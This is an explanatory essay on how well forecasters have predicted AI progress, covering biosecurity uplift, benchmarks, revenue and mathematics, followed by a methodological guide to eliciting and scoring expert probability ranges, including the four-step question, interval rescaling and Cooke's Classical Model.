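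The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 met one of the study's thresholds in April 2025. AI had probably also met a second threshold, on long written questions about biological threats. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at only 0.4% if AI companies also prevented jailbreaks and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders.

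Two people who both gave a median date after 2030 could have given 2025 very different chances, such as 10% and 0.1%. The missed median is therefore little evidence about whether the respondents' ranges were wide enough. Still, AI reached the milestone within months of the survey, which suggests that many respondents didn't know how good the existing models were.

Forecasters made the opposite mistake about how much AI would help people with laboratory work. In 2025 Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks, all the materials and very little instruction to try tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and getting cells to produce a virus. Active Site randomly assigned some novices to use only the internet and the rest to also use several language models, including some with their biosecurity safeguards removed.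 Before the results were in, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each group would complete all three tasks, as reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
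| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual rates correspond to five successes among 76 people without language models and four among 77 with them, so chance could account for some of the gap between forecasts and results. If the true rate without language models were 12%, as the median forecaster thought, five or fewer people would succeed about 9% of the time. But if the true rate with language models were 27%, the median forecast for that group, the probability of four or fewer successes would be about one in a million. At the superforecasters' 16%, it would be about one in 280. Language models may still have helped a little, since four successes out of 77 is compatible with a true rate as high as 13%, about half the median forecast.

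The virologists were furthest off, which may seem odd because they know how hard this work is. There were only 17 of them, so the exact gap is uncertain, and Parry and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions about who forecasts best from a single trial. As with the virology test, these figures are medians, so they show that most forecasters guessed too high but not how many had allowed for a result as low as 5%.

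After seeing the trial's results, forecasters predicted that 7% of the language-model group would succeed in a 2026 repeat with newer models, with quartiles of 6% and 7.5%. If that group again had 77 people, the only result inside that range would be five successes, which would happen about 18% of the time even if the true rate were exactly 7%. If the quartiles describe the forecasters' own uncertainty, the range is far too narrow, since it should contain the result half the time. If they describe the spread of best guesses across the panel, they show that the guesses clustered around the one number all the forecasters had just seen.

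The same forecasters were also asked about a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and their median before seeing the results was again 0.3%. By then, models had already passed the virology test that an earlier panel had expected to raise the risk to 1.5%. The forecasters did not necessarily contradict themselves, because the panels differed and the second survey also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. Still, answers of the form "if AI could do this, the risk would be that" should be treated with caution, because people may not move their estimates as far when AI actually does it. After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

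Anyone using such forecasts to model misuse has to decide which of these two misses is more relevant. The virology test measures a model's knowledge, while the trial measured what an untrained person can do with a model, which also depends on manual skill and patience. Forecasts could therefore be much too low for the test and much too high for the trial, as they were in 2025.

### Close on benchmarks, far off on revenue

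The best recent results come from an AI Digest survey in which 421 respondents forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared the median forecasts with the outcomes. The medians were almost exactly right on FrontierMath and on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems, where the forecast was 1.1 and the best model scored 1.13. They were too high on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems (88% forecast, 80.9% actual). They were too low on OSWorld, which tests simple computer use (60% forecast, 72.6% actual), and too low by a wider margin on Cybench.

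These respondents mostly came from AI Digest's newsletter and X posts, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. They also forecast only about a year ahead, while XPT participants forecast two or three years ahead. Either difference could explain why they did better. Within the survey, though, people who expected human-level AI soon were no more accurate than those who expected it later, so expecting it soon doesn't by itself seem to have helped.

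Respondents' biggest miss was on revenue, which they underestimated. The survey gave them a starting figure of $4.7 billion for the three companies, based partly on a number for OpenAI from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the starting figure, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion. The outdated starting figure therefore explains roughly 40% of the miss, and the rest came from revenue growing 4.8 times in a year rather than 3.4. Respondents overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

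The respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave 60% for cybersecurity and 65% for autonomy, and OpenAI raised both from low to medium. They gave only 30% for a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI raised that rating too. Events that a calibrated forecaster rates at 30% happen about three times in ten, so the third answer is only a slight miss. Epoch AI found from the written explanations that many respondents had doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. The Active Site trial gives that doubt some support, at least for the models of mid-2025.

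### Two Millennium Prize problems

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) should eventually provide a much larger record, but it can't be used to measure how often experts' own 90% intervals contain the outcome. Its experts give only a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile for each quantity (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025). The researchers estimate the rest by fitting a curve through those three points, and they warn that it may be less reliable in the tails. Once the outcomes are known, anyone can check whether the ranges between the 25th and 75th percentiles contain half of them. Checking the 95th percentiles, which matter most for catastrophes, would test the curve as much as the experts.

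In August and September 2025, LEAP asked experts how likely AI was to solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics that each carry a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median forecasts of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance, while another quarter gave 10% or less.

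It took about a year. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof by one of its internal systems that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion can break down (*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with Anthropic's model Claude. Two bodies connected with the proof-checking language Lean endorsed it the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

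Yet the 10% forecast was probably too high. LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute does, and the institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. A proof from September 2026 can't meet those conditions before September 2028. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the LEAP study, anticipated this delay in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, where he gives 2% for 2027 because of the waiting period, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

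The 2030 question is still open. The Clay Institute took more than seven years after publication to decide on the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium problem settled earlier. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that the Riemann proof is about 17 million lines of code and that the institute wants mathematicians to understand it. So the typical expert was too pessimistic about the mathematics but too optimistic about the question as LEAP wrote it. Either way, one event with a 10% probability is weak evidence about calibration.

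A more recent LEAP forecast will probably prove too low. In April and May 2026, the panel predicted the length of software tasks that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, with length measured by how long a human expert would need. The best model at the time could handle tasks of 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median forecast of 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On May 8, before the survey had closed, the testing organisation METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

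Nobody has yet combined these pieces as the Forecasting Research Institute did for XPT. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes identifying LEAP's most accurate forecasters as future work.

### Too slow, too narrow or both

To distinguish a bias towards slow progress from ranges that are too narrow, researchers need full probability distributions for many questions. The best source is a Metaculus tournament that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions about AI had clear answers.

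Overall, the forecasts showed no bias in either direction, but the crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of papers in various AI fields. According to Open Philanthropy's analysis, some of these measures have little to do with AI progress. For example, the computing questions were partly about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

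The tournament results also suggest that the crowd's forecasts were too narrow. When the crowd overestimated progress, the outcome was more likely to fall below its 10th percentile than between the 10th percentile and the median. If the crowd were calibrated, only one in five of those outcomes would fall that low. An overall statistical test found nothing wrong with the distributions, but such a test isn't very sensitive with 69 questions. About 19 outcomes, rather than the expected seven, would have to fall below the 10th percentile for that excess alone to make the crowd fail at the usual 5% level.

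The record shows both faults, but the bias is better established, and only for benchmarks. It appeared on Hypermind, in XPT and on Metaculus, where different people answered different questions, though much of this evidence comes from the same burst of progress in language models around 2022. Outside benchmarks, forecasters have underestimated revenue and overestimated laboratory help, public concern and the number of papers.

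The evidence that AI forecasters' ranges are too narrow comes from relatively few intervals, and several of the failures share a cause. It is enough to show that AI forecasters are not immune to the overprecision found in other fields, but not to estimate how often their ranges contain the outcome, as the surveys of chief financial officers did. Some AI forecasts also had ranges that held up, including those of the 2016 researchers and the Metaculus crowd of 2022.

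Someone whose benchmark forecasts keep coming out too low should therefore move the whole range up rather than just widen it. Estimates of harm also depend on what people manage to do with AI, which forecasters in the Active Site trial overestimated. Raising these estimates because AI beat the benchmark forecasts could make them less accurate. Until there are more results like that trial's, the record gives more reason to widen estimates of harm in both directions than to raise them.

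## How to ask an expert for a range

The way an analyst words a question can change how often an expert's ranges contain the truth. Soll and Klayman (2004) asked some people for an 80% interval in a single question. They asked others for each end separately, first a figure that the true value had a 10% chance of falling below, and then a figure it had a 10% chance of exceeding. The intervals from the single question contained the truth 39% of the time. Asking for each end separately raised that to 57%, a large gain but still well short of 80%.

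The gain fits the idea that people recall too few scenarios. Suppose an expert thinks of three ways things could turn out, drawn at random from everything that could happen, and reports the lowest and the highest. The real outcome is equally likely to rank first, second, third or last among the four, so it falls outside the range half the time. The expert would need 19 scenarios to reduce that to one time in ten. Asking for each end separately makes the expert search their memory twice. Teigen and Jørgensen (2005) asked one group only for low ends and another only for high ends. The gap between the two groups' answers was wider than the ranges given by people asked for both.

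Another proposed cause is anchoring, in which the expert starts from a best guess and adjusts too little. If that were the main cause, giving the best guess first should narrow the range. But Block and Harper, in *Overconfidence in Estimation* (1991), found that people who first wrote down a best guess were less overprecise. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, found no difference when 550 members of the public estimated percentages, such as the share of an adult's bones that are in the head, with the best guess either first or last. The ranges averaged roughly 40 points on a 100-point scale in both orders. People may silently form a best guess even when not asked for one, so these experiments can't rule out anchoring. They do suggest that reordering the questions won't eliminate overprecision.

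Experts may also give narrow ranges because people prefer them to wide ones. McKenzie and colleagues imagine two estimates of a house's selling price, one of $480,000 to $520,000 and the other of $200,000 to $800,000. If the house sells for $525,000, only the wide range was right, but many people would probably still prefer the narrow one because it is more useful for deciding what to bid. Yaniv and Foster found in experiments that people care about informativeness as well as accuracy, both when they give ranges and when they judge other people's. *Eliciting Expert Opinion in Acquisition Cost and Schedule Estimating* (Brown, 2019) shows the same pressure in the US military. Brown's evidence suggested that cost analysts should widen experts' ranges by more than the customary 30%, but he kept to 30% because a bigger change might offend the expert and put off decision-makers. None of these researchers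 measured how much the wish to seem useful narrows ranges, so this cause is plausible but the size of its effect is hard to estimate.

### Before the expert gives a number

A range can be too narrow because the expert has answered an easier question than the one the analyst meant. Brown gives the example of someone who estimates a project's cost by assuming, without saying so, that the design won't change, but who thinks a change very likely when asked. The analyst can avoid this by asking a question with one measurable answer. If the question is "How much damage will AI-enabled crime do in 2027?", each expert has to decide what counts as damage and as AI-enabled. A better question is "What total loss will the FBI report for cyber-enabled crime in 2027?", because the FBI will publish the answer. That figure won't include all the harm the analyst cares about, so the analyst also needs a separate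 estimate of how much goes unreported.

Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, advise analysts to state the time, place, units and method of measurement in each question, and to have at least two specialists check the draft. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, put 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef to 76 people. The agencies that collect the data had reviewed the wording, but two questions still turned out to be ambiguous, and nobody could score a third because the method for counting stranded turtles changed during the study. Asked how many crown-of-thorns starfish divers would see on each two-minute tow behind a boat, one participant answered 60 and later corrected it to 0.6, while the true figure was 0.14.

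The guide recommends starting with a meeting or call where the analysts explain why they need judgements and go through the questions. Experts may consult anyone except each other until they have given their first estimates. The analysts also hold back most background data until then, because people anchor on any figure they see, even an irrelevant one. The outdated revenue figure in the AI Digest survey shows this danger. Withholding data has a drawback, especially in AI, where experts' knowledge goes out of date quickly. Supplying the data between the first and second estimates, as the guide suggests, mostly solves this problem.

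Practice with feedback has produced some of the largest improvements on record. Brown describes a study by Goldenson and Stoddard (2013) in which graduate students with industry experience estimated the size of completed software projects and the work they had taken. The students were supposed to give ranges certain to contain the answer. In the first round, 10% of them succeeded. After hearing that they were overconfident, 50% did, and after more feedback, 70% did, while the other 30% still missed the answer. Some of the gain may have come from repeating the task or from learning that the researchers wanted wide ranges.

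Feedback probably has to be frequent and blunt to work this well. The chief financial officers who forecast the S&P 500 barely widened their ranges after a miss. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* notes that a lot of practice with immediate, unambiguous feedback can reduce overconfidence, but that people rarely get such feedback. Experts on AI catastrophe get almost none. Hemming and colleagues suggest practising by forecasting things that resolve within days, such as the weather, traffic or stock prices. This at least teaches people what a 90% interval should feel like, though the skill may not carry over fully, as Bailey's national laboratories found.

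### The four-step question

Most researchers who ask for a range fix the confidence level and let the expert choose the ends. The four-step question lets the expert choose both. The analyst asks, in this order:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest plausible value?
2. Realistically, what is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value is between your lowest and highest?

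The last question is the important one because people seem to be better at judging how likely a given range is to contain the answer than at producing a range to match a given likelihood. Teigen and Jørgensen found that people were less overprecise when they could assign their own confidence level to a range. High confidence levels also seem to be the hardest to meet. Budescu and Du (2007) found that people's 90% intervals were too narrow, their 70% intervals about right and their 50% intervals too wide. Some analysts therefore ask for lower levels from the start. For example, *Health Opportunity Costs* asked clinicians and policy experts for 80% intervals.

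*Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) tests the format directly. Its three studies included 79 experts in all, who predicted either rates of infectious disease or populations of marine invertebrates. Two of the studies compared the four-step question with a three-point version, in which the researchers set the confidence level. The four-step question reduced overconfidence by about 0.6 standard deviations, a respectable effect, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 1.18, so the true benefit could be close to nothing or very large.

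Probabilities need a different method from quantities. If an expert says that a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening, asking how confident they are in the 2% is asking for a probability of a probability, which most people find baffling. For single events, Hemming and colleagues recommend in their guide asking only for the lowest, highest and best estimates of the chance. The resulting range, say from 0.5% to 5%, may be useful in discussion, but nobody can score it like a range for a quantity.

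After getting the range, the analyst asks the expert for reasons the truth could lie outside it. Brown suggests telling the expert to suppose the true figure turned out to be above the high end, then asking what could have caused that and whether the expert wants to move the high end. This is another way to help the expert recall more scenarios. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* points out that written reasons also help the analyst spot an expert who has relied on one recent event.

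The evidence that giving reasons widens experts' ranges enough is weaker than the advice to ask for reasons suggests. Herzog and Hertwig (2009) had people assume their first estimate was wrong, think of why, and estimate again. The average of the two estimates was more accurate than when people simply guessed twice, but that is an improvement in the best guess, not in the range. *Testing best practices to reduce the overconfidence bias in multi-criteria decision analysis* reports tests of counterfactual questions and hypothetical bets. An expert with the right median should be equally willing to bet that the true value is above or below it. A betting procedure based on this was quite good at correcting medians, but the methods for widening ranges did less well.

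Some researchers would have the expert spread 100% of probability over every possible answer instead of giving a range. In *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (2010), Haran, Moore and Morewedge divided the possible answers into bins and asked for the probability of each. Haran's dissertation reports that intervals built from these answers contained the truth more often than either 90% intervals or separate 5th and 95th percentiles. People who had used the bins also considered a broader range of values when they later gave ordinary intervals. But in *Do Belief Distributions Reduce Overconfidence?* (2019), Hu and Simmons were surprised to find the opposite. When people predicted sports results and other participants' preferences, filling in a whole distribution usually made them more confident in their predictions, apparently by reinforcing what they already believed. The two teams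 measured different things, so both could be right. Bins may give better ranges while making people surer of their favourite answer. An analyst who uses bins should probably avoid asking for a verdict straight afterwards.

### Turning a 70% range into a 90% interval

Experts who choose their own confidence levels choose different ones, so the analyst has to rescale their ranges before comparing them. Hemming and colleagues' guide multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by the desired confidence level and divides it by the stated one. With lowest value L, highest value U, best guess B, stated confidence C and desired level S:

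- new low end = B − (B − L) × S/C
- new high end = B + (U − B) × S/C

In a hypothetical example, an expert expects the FBI to report $30 billion in losses for 2027. The expert's lowest plausible value is $24 billion, the highest is $45 billion, and the expert is 70% confident in that range. To get a 90% interval, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/70, or about 1.29. The low end moves from $6 billion to $7.7 billion below the best guess, and the high end moves from $15 billion to $19.3 billion above it. The new interval is $22.3 billion to $49.3 billion.

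Scaling the range linearly assumes that confidence grows in proportion to distance from the best guess, which is implausible in a tail. Suppose an expert's best guess is $30 billion in losses, and an upper end $15 billion above it goes with 70% confidence. Linear scaling then puts the 100% limit $21.4 billion above the best guess, which would mean the expert thinks losses above $51.4 billion are impossible. Under a bell curve, whose tails thin out gradually, the same answers imply a wider interval. The upper end is higher still if the bell curve describes the logarithm of losses, which is often more realistic for damage.

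| Assumed shape | 90% interval from the same four answers |
|---|---|
| Straight line | $22.3 billion to $49.3 billion |
| Bell curve, with its own spread on each side | $20.5 billion to $53.8 billion |
| Bell curve on a logarithmic scale | $21.1 billion to $57.1 billion |

If the ordinary bell curve is right, the truth has only an 82% chance of falling within the straight-line interval, and a 9% chance rather than 5% of exceeding its high end. The analyst would have added overprecision that the expert's own estimate didn't have. Rescaling to 80% instead would add less overprecision, since that interval would have a 76% chance of containing the truth.

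Hemming and colleagues use the straight line mainly so that experts can compare their ranges on a graph, and they tell experts to change any rescaled end that doesn't match their beliefs. That is reasonable for discussion, but someone who needs a 95th percentile for a worst-case estimate shouldn't leave it to the formula. The analyst also can't tell from the four questions how the expert would divide the missing 30% between the two sides. An expert on cybercrime might put 5% below the range and 25% above it, and then both 90% ends are wrong. Brown's alternative is to ask separately how likely the value is to fall below the low figure and how likely it is to fall above the high one. The analyst can then show the expert the rescaled end and ask what could push losses past it.

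### Private estimates, discussion and revision

Experts usually give their first estimates in private, so that a senior or talkative colleague can't set the number for everyone. The next steps depend on the protocol. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) compares several that health researchers use, including Delphi, IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") and SHELF (the Sheffield Elicitation Framework).

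| | Delphi | IDEA | SHELF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who talks to whom | Experts don't talk; they see a summary of the group's answers between rounds | Experts discuss their first answers with each other and a facilitator | Each expert works with a facilitator, then the whole group meets with one |
| What the experts give | Private estimates, revised over several rounds | Private estimates twice, usually by the four-step question | Private estimates first, then a joint one |
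| Who produces the final result | The group, by converging, or the analyst, by averaging after a fixed number of rounds | The analyst, by combining the second estimates | The group, by agreeing on one distribution |

Delphi exposes experts to the least social pressure, which *The Delphi technique in ecology and biological conservation* (2015) considers a major strength. But an expert who sees only that everyone else's number is lower can't tell whether the others know something or have misread the question. IDEA lets experts find out by discussing their estimates. In one of the reef groups, all but one of the best guesses about the starfish were 0.5 or less, and the exception raised the group's average to 10.16. After discussion, the average was 0.32, far closer to the true value of 0.14.

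SHELF is the most demanding method for a group. If its members can't agree, the facilitator asks them how a rational, impartial observer would describe their views after hearing the whole discussion. This guards against false agreement, because an observer who had heard a real dispute should end up with a wide distribution. But Soares and colleagues warn that it takes an experienced facilitator. They think SHELF may suit subjects about which little is known, because experts can learn from each other. They also think methods that aim for consensus are less suitable when the client wants to know where more research is needed, because these methods can hide disagreement. Both points apply to estimates of AI catastrophe. IDEA seems the better compromise for them, because experts can share what they know without having to agree.

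Discussion appears to help a little. In the reef study, the median group's 80% intervals contained the true value on 9 of 13 questions before discussion and 10 of 13 after it. The typical interval was no wider afterwards, so the improvement came from better-placed intervals. Of the 45 people who changed any of their ranges, 25 captured more true values than before and eight captured fewer. The study had no group that revised without discussion, so revising alone might have helped just as much.

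Researchers in New Zealand got a different result when they asked experts about risks to coastal bays before and after a workshop. The experts' ranges grew wider, according to *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts*. The researchers take this as evidence that workshops can reduce overconfidence. This is encouraging, but a wider range is only better if the old one was too narrow or the new one contains the truth more often.

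### How much overprecision remains

Brown's meta-analysis gives a rough idea of how well professionals estimate ranges without most of these steps. It combines 17 surveys in which business and engineering professionals gave about 21,000 ranges in their own fields. The table lists it alongside the studies that used or tested the four-step question.

| Source | Who answered | Intended coverage | Actual coverage |
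|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | Business and engineering professionals | 50% | 21% |
| | | 80% | 33% |
| | | 90% | 45% |
| | | 95% | 31% |
| | | 100% | 36% |
| Speirs-Bridge and colleagues | Epidemiologists, public health experts and ecologists | 80% | 68% |
| Mandel and colleagues | Members of the public | 80% | 62% to 67% |
| Hemming and colleagues, reef study | Groups, before discussion | 80% | 69% |
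| | Groups, after discussion | 80% | 77% |

The jump from 33% to 68% doesn't measure the effect of the four-step question. Brown's figure for 80% intervals comes entirely from the survey of chief financial officers, who were forecasting the stock market through two crashes, and starfish and infection rates may be easier to estimate. The comparison that Speirs-Bridge and colleagues made within their own studies is a fairer guide, but it leaves the size of the benefit very uncertain. Mandel and colleagues' volunteers also did nearly as well as the experts, which suggests that the format or the questions matter more here than expertise.

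Still, the 68% figure is useful for planning an elicitation. If errors follow a bell curve and the ranges are well centred, experts whose 80% intervals contain the truth 68% of the time need ranges about 29% wider. Without that widening, their 90% intervals would contain the truth about 80% of the time, missing twice as often as they should. This is probably optimistic for worst-case estimates, because people's ranges tend to be least accurate near the ends.

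Analysts can try to correct the remaining overconfidence by widening the expert's range mathematically. The US military's cost handbook treats an expert's range as covering only 70% of what could happen, a rule based on a 1970s survey in which 1,000 petroleum engineers answered questions such as the area of Canada. Even this rule may not widen ranges enough, because no more than 70% of the ranges contained the truth in any of Brown's 17 surveys. *Testing the effectiveness of debiasing techniques to reduce overprecision* compares three remedies under two ways of asking. Automatically stretching the tails worked better when the analyst named values and asked the expert for probabilities than when the analyst named probabilities and asked for values. In the FBI example, the analyst would ask for the chance that losses exceed $60 billion instead of a 95th percentile, then widen the result. However,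 an expert who knows that the analyst will stretch every answer has a reason to give narrower ones.

### Agreement without accuracy, and ranges that say nothing

Discussion can make a panel look better informed without making it so. Suppose five experts estimate next year's losses from a type of attack at $10, $20, $30, $40 and $50 billion, and after talking for an hour they all settle on $30 billion. If the true figure is $80 billion, their average was off by $50 billion both before and after the discussion, but a reader who sees only the final answers will think the experts are sure.

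The reef participants showed little sign of this. If anything, they were too stubborn, changing their best guess on a median of three questions out of 13. But they had exchanged comments through a facilitator, under code names, and nobody had asked them to agree. A panel that meets in person to produce one number for a regulator would face more pressure to agree. Hemming and colleagues' guide recommends publishing every expert's final range beside the group's, which lets readers see how much disagreement is left. Publishing the first-round ranges as well would show how much disagreement the discussion removed, and the reasons experts gave would show whether they changed their ranges because of new evidence or out of politeness.

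Ranges can also be too wide to be useful. An expert could get exactly 90% coverage by answering "between nothing and a quadrillion dollars" to nine questions and "between one and two dollars" to the tenth. This is why the four-step question asks for "realistic" and "plausible" limits, and why researchers score how informative the ranges are as well as their coverage. In the reef study, they divided the width of each person's range by the distance between the lowest and highest limits anyone gave for that question. The typical score was 0.20, so a typical range excluded most of the values that someone in the group considered possible.

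Slightly wider ranges can contain the truth much more often. In the reef study, women's 80% intervals contained the truth 81% of the time and men's 61%, although the women's were wider by only about 5% of the full span. The women's best guesses were also slightly more accurate, which explains part of the difference. This is one study, and the researchers hadn't expected the result, but the gap between men and women was more than twice as large as the gain from discussion. Participants had nominated 85 men and 37 women when asked to name experts.

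Sometimes a very wide range accurately reflects what experts know. Soares and colleagues give the example of infection rates for a new virus, about which experts may have seen too little to narrow the possibilities at all. An analyst can then split the question into parts that experts know more about, such as how many attacks there will be and what each will cost. If the ranges for those parts are just as wide, pressing the experts will narrow the ranges without adding to what the experts know.

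## How to score experts on questions with known answers

Even after careful questioning, some experts give much better ranges than others, and reputation doesn't predict which ones. In *Expert Elicitation*, Colson and Cooke (2018) describe a review of six panels whose members rated each other. The ratings correlated with publications and years of experience, but not with how well members did on questions with known answers.

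Roger Cooke's Classical Model relies on these seed questions instead. Experts who do well on them get more weight on the target questions, the ones the client cares about.

### The calibration score

The calibration score depends on how many true answers fall into each of the four bins that an expert's 5th percentile, median and 95th percentile create. Suppose two experts answer the same ten seed questions:

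| | Below the 5th percentile | 5th percentile to median | Median to 95th percentile | Above the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share | 5% | 45% | 45% | 5% |
| True answers, expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| True answers, expert B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The analyst first measures how far the observed shares (s) are from the expected shares (p), using a quantity called relative information:

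I = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

An empty bin adds nothing to the sum. I is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they differ more. For expert A, each outer bin adds 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05), or 0.069, and each inner bin adds 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45), or −0.047, for a total of 0.044. Expert B's total is 0.751.

The analyst then multiplies I by twice the number of questions, which gives 0.89 for expert A and 15.0 for expert B. Hanea and Nane (2021) explain in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* that this figure roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom if the expert's percentiles are accurate and the questions are independent. There are three degrees of freedom because any three of the four shares determine the fourth. The calibration score is the chance that a draw from this distribution would be at least as large as the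 expert's figure. It is about 0.83 for expert A and 0.0018 for expert B, so someone with accurate percentiles would do as badly as expert B only about once in 550 tests.

With ten questions, the highest possible score is 0.83, because a perfect score would require half a true value in each outer bin. Small differences between good scores mean little. Hanea and Nane give the example of two experts whose estimates are identical except for four medians. One expert gets those four medians exactly right, but the method counts a true value equal to the median in the bin below. That expert's counts become 1, 6, 2 and 1, giving a score of 0.39 instead of 0.83 despite the better medians.

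The calibration score also does not measure how far outside the range an answer falls. If an expert's 95th percentile for some loss is $1 trillion, true losses of $1.1 trillion and $50 trillion count as the same miss. Two experts can therefore have equal scores even if one misses by far more whenever the answer is extreme.

### The information score

The information score measures how concentrated an expert's distribution is, which penalises uselessly wide ranges. It uses the same formula, but compares the expert's probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% with the share of the question's whole range that each bin covers. The whole range usually runs from the lowest to the highest of all the experts' percentiles and the true answer, extended by 10% at each end. For percentages, the analyst can use 0 to 100.

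Suppose expert A answers one such question with 30, 50 and 70. The bins then cover 30%, 20%, 20% and 30% of the range, and A's information score is 0.55. Expert B answers 40, 50 and 60, an interval half as wide, and scores 1.15. Someone who answers 5, 50 and 95 scores zero, because those answers spread the probability evenly over the whole range. The analyst averages each expert's scores over all the seed questions.

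A wide interval can still be informative by this measure. An expert who answers 15, 17 and 75 also scores 1.15, because 45% of the probability lies between 15 and 17.

For estimates of damage, much depends on whether the analyst measures the range in dollars or on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase covers the same distance. Take a hypothetical question whose range runs from $10 billion to $10 trillion:

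| Expert's percentiles | Information score in dollars | Information score on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion, $500 billion, $1 trillion | 2.02 | 0.78 |
| $1 trillion, $5 trillion, $9 trillion | 0.04 | 0.98 |

The expert who expects enormous losses seems to have given almost no information when losses are measured in dollars, but is the more informative of the two on a logarithmic scale. Hanea and Nane's rule of thumb is to use a logarithmic scale when the experts' figures span more than four orders of magnitude, which these don't. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, recommends it whenever people reason in orders of magnitude, as they often do about catastrophes. Cooke's advice seems better here, since the dollar scale could give experts less weight merely for expecting large losses.

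### From two scores to a weight

An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the information score, and experts whose calibration score is below a chosen cut-off get no weight. Suppose the two experts' answers above are typical of their information scores. Before any cut-off, the products are:

- Expert A: 0.83 × 0.55 = 0.46
- Expert B: 0.0018 × 1.15 = 0.0021

Expert B gets less than 0.5% of the total weight despite being twice as informative as expert A. To get equal weight, expert B would have to be about 460 times as informative. According to Cooke, information scores within a panel usually differ by less than a factor of three, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude. The calibration score therefore largely determines the weights, and the information score mostly matters between experts who are about equally well calibrated.

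Colson and Cooke describe a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes where the same thing happened. Nine experts answered 13 seed questions on topics such as commercial fishing, and their calibration scores ranged from 0.45 down to about two in a billion. The best-calibrated expert had the least informative ranges but got 65% of the weight, and the second-best calibrated got the other 35%. The expert with the most informative ranges had the worst calibration score and got no weight.

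Multiplying the scores keeps a vague expert from getting much weight, but only if someone else on the panel is both well calibrated and informative. Suppose a third expert answers 2, 50 and 98 to every percentage question. If five true answers fall on each side of the median, this expert gets a respectable calibration score of 0.55. But the information score is only 0.03, so the expert gets about 4% of expert A's weight. If expert A weren't on the panel, the vague expert would get about nine times expert B's weight.

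The cut-off has a more technical purpose. Cooke wants experts to get their best expected score by stating what they really believe, a property that statisticians call strict propriety. The product of the two scores has this property over a large number of questions if experts below a cut-off get no weight. The theory doesn't specify where the cut-off should be, and Cooke describes three ways to choose it:

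- The analyst can use a conventional level such as 0.05 or 0.01.
- The analyst can try different cut-offs and keep the one whose weighted combination does best on the seed questions. This often leaves only one or two experts with any weight.
- The analyst can set the cut-off low enough to include everyone. If the analyst decides this after seeing the results, the rule is no longer strictly proper.

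Under a conventional cut-off, a single answer can decide whether an expert gets any weight. With ten questions, the calibration score can fall from 0.10 to 0.014 if one correct answer is just above the expert's 95th percentile instead of just below it, and a cut-off of 0.05 then gives the expert no weight. Above the cut-off, the weights also depend on differences that Hanea and Nane consider meaningless. In their example, the expert with four perfect medians would get only about half the other expert's weight if the two had equal information scores.

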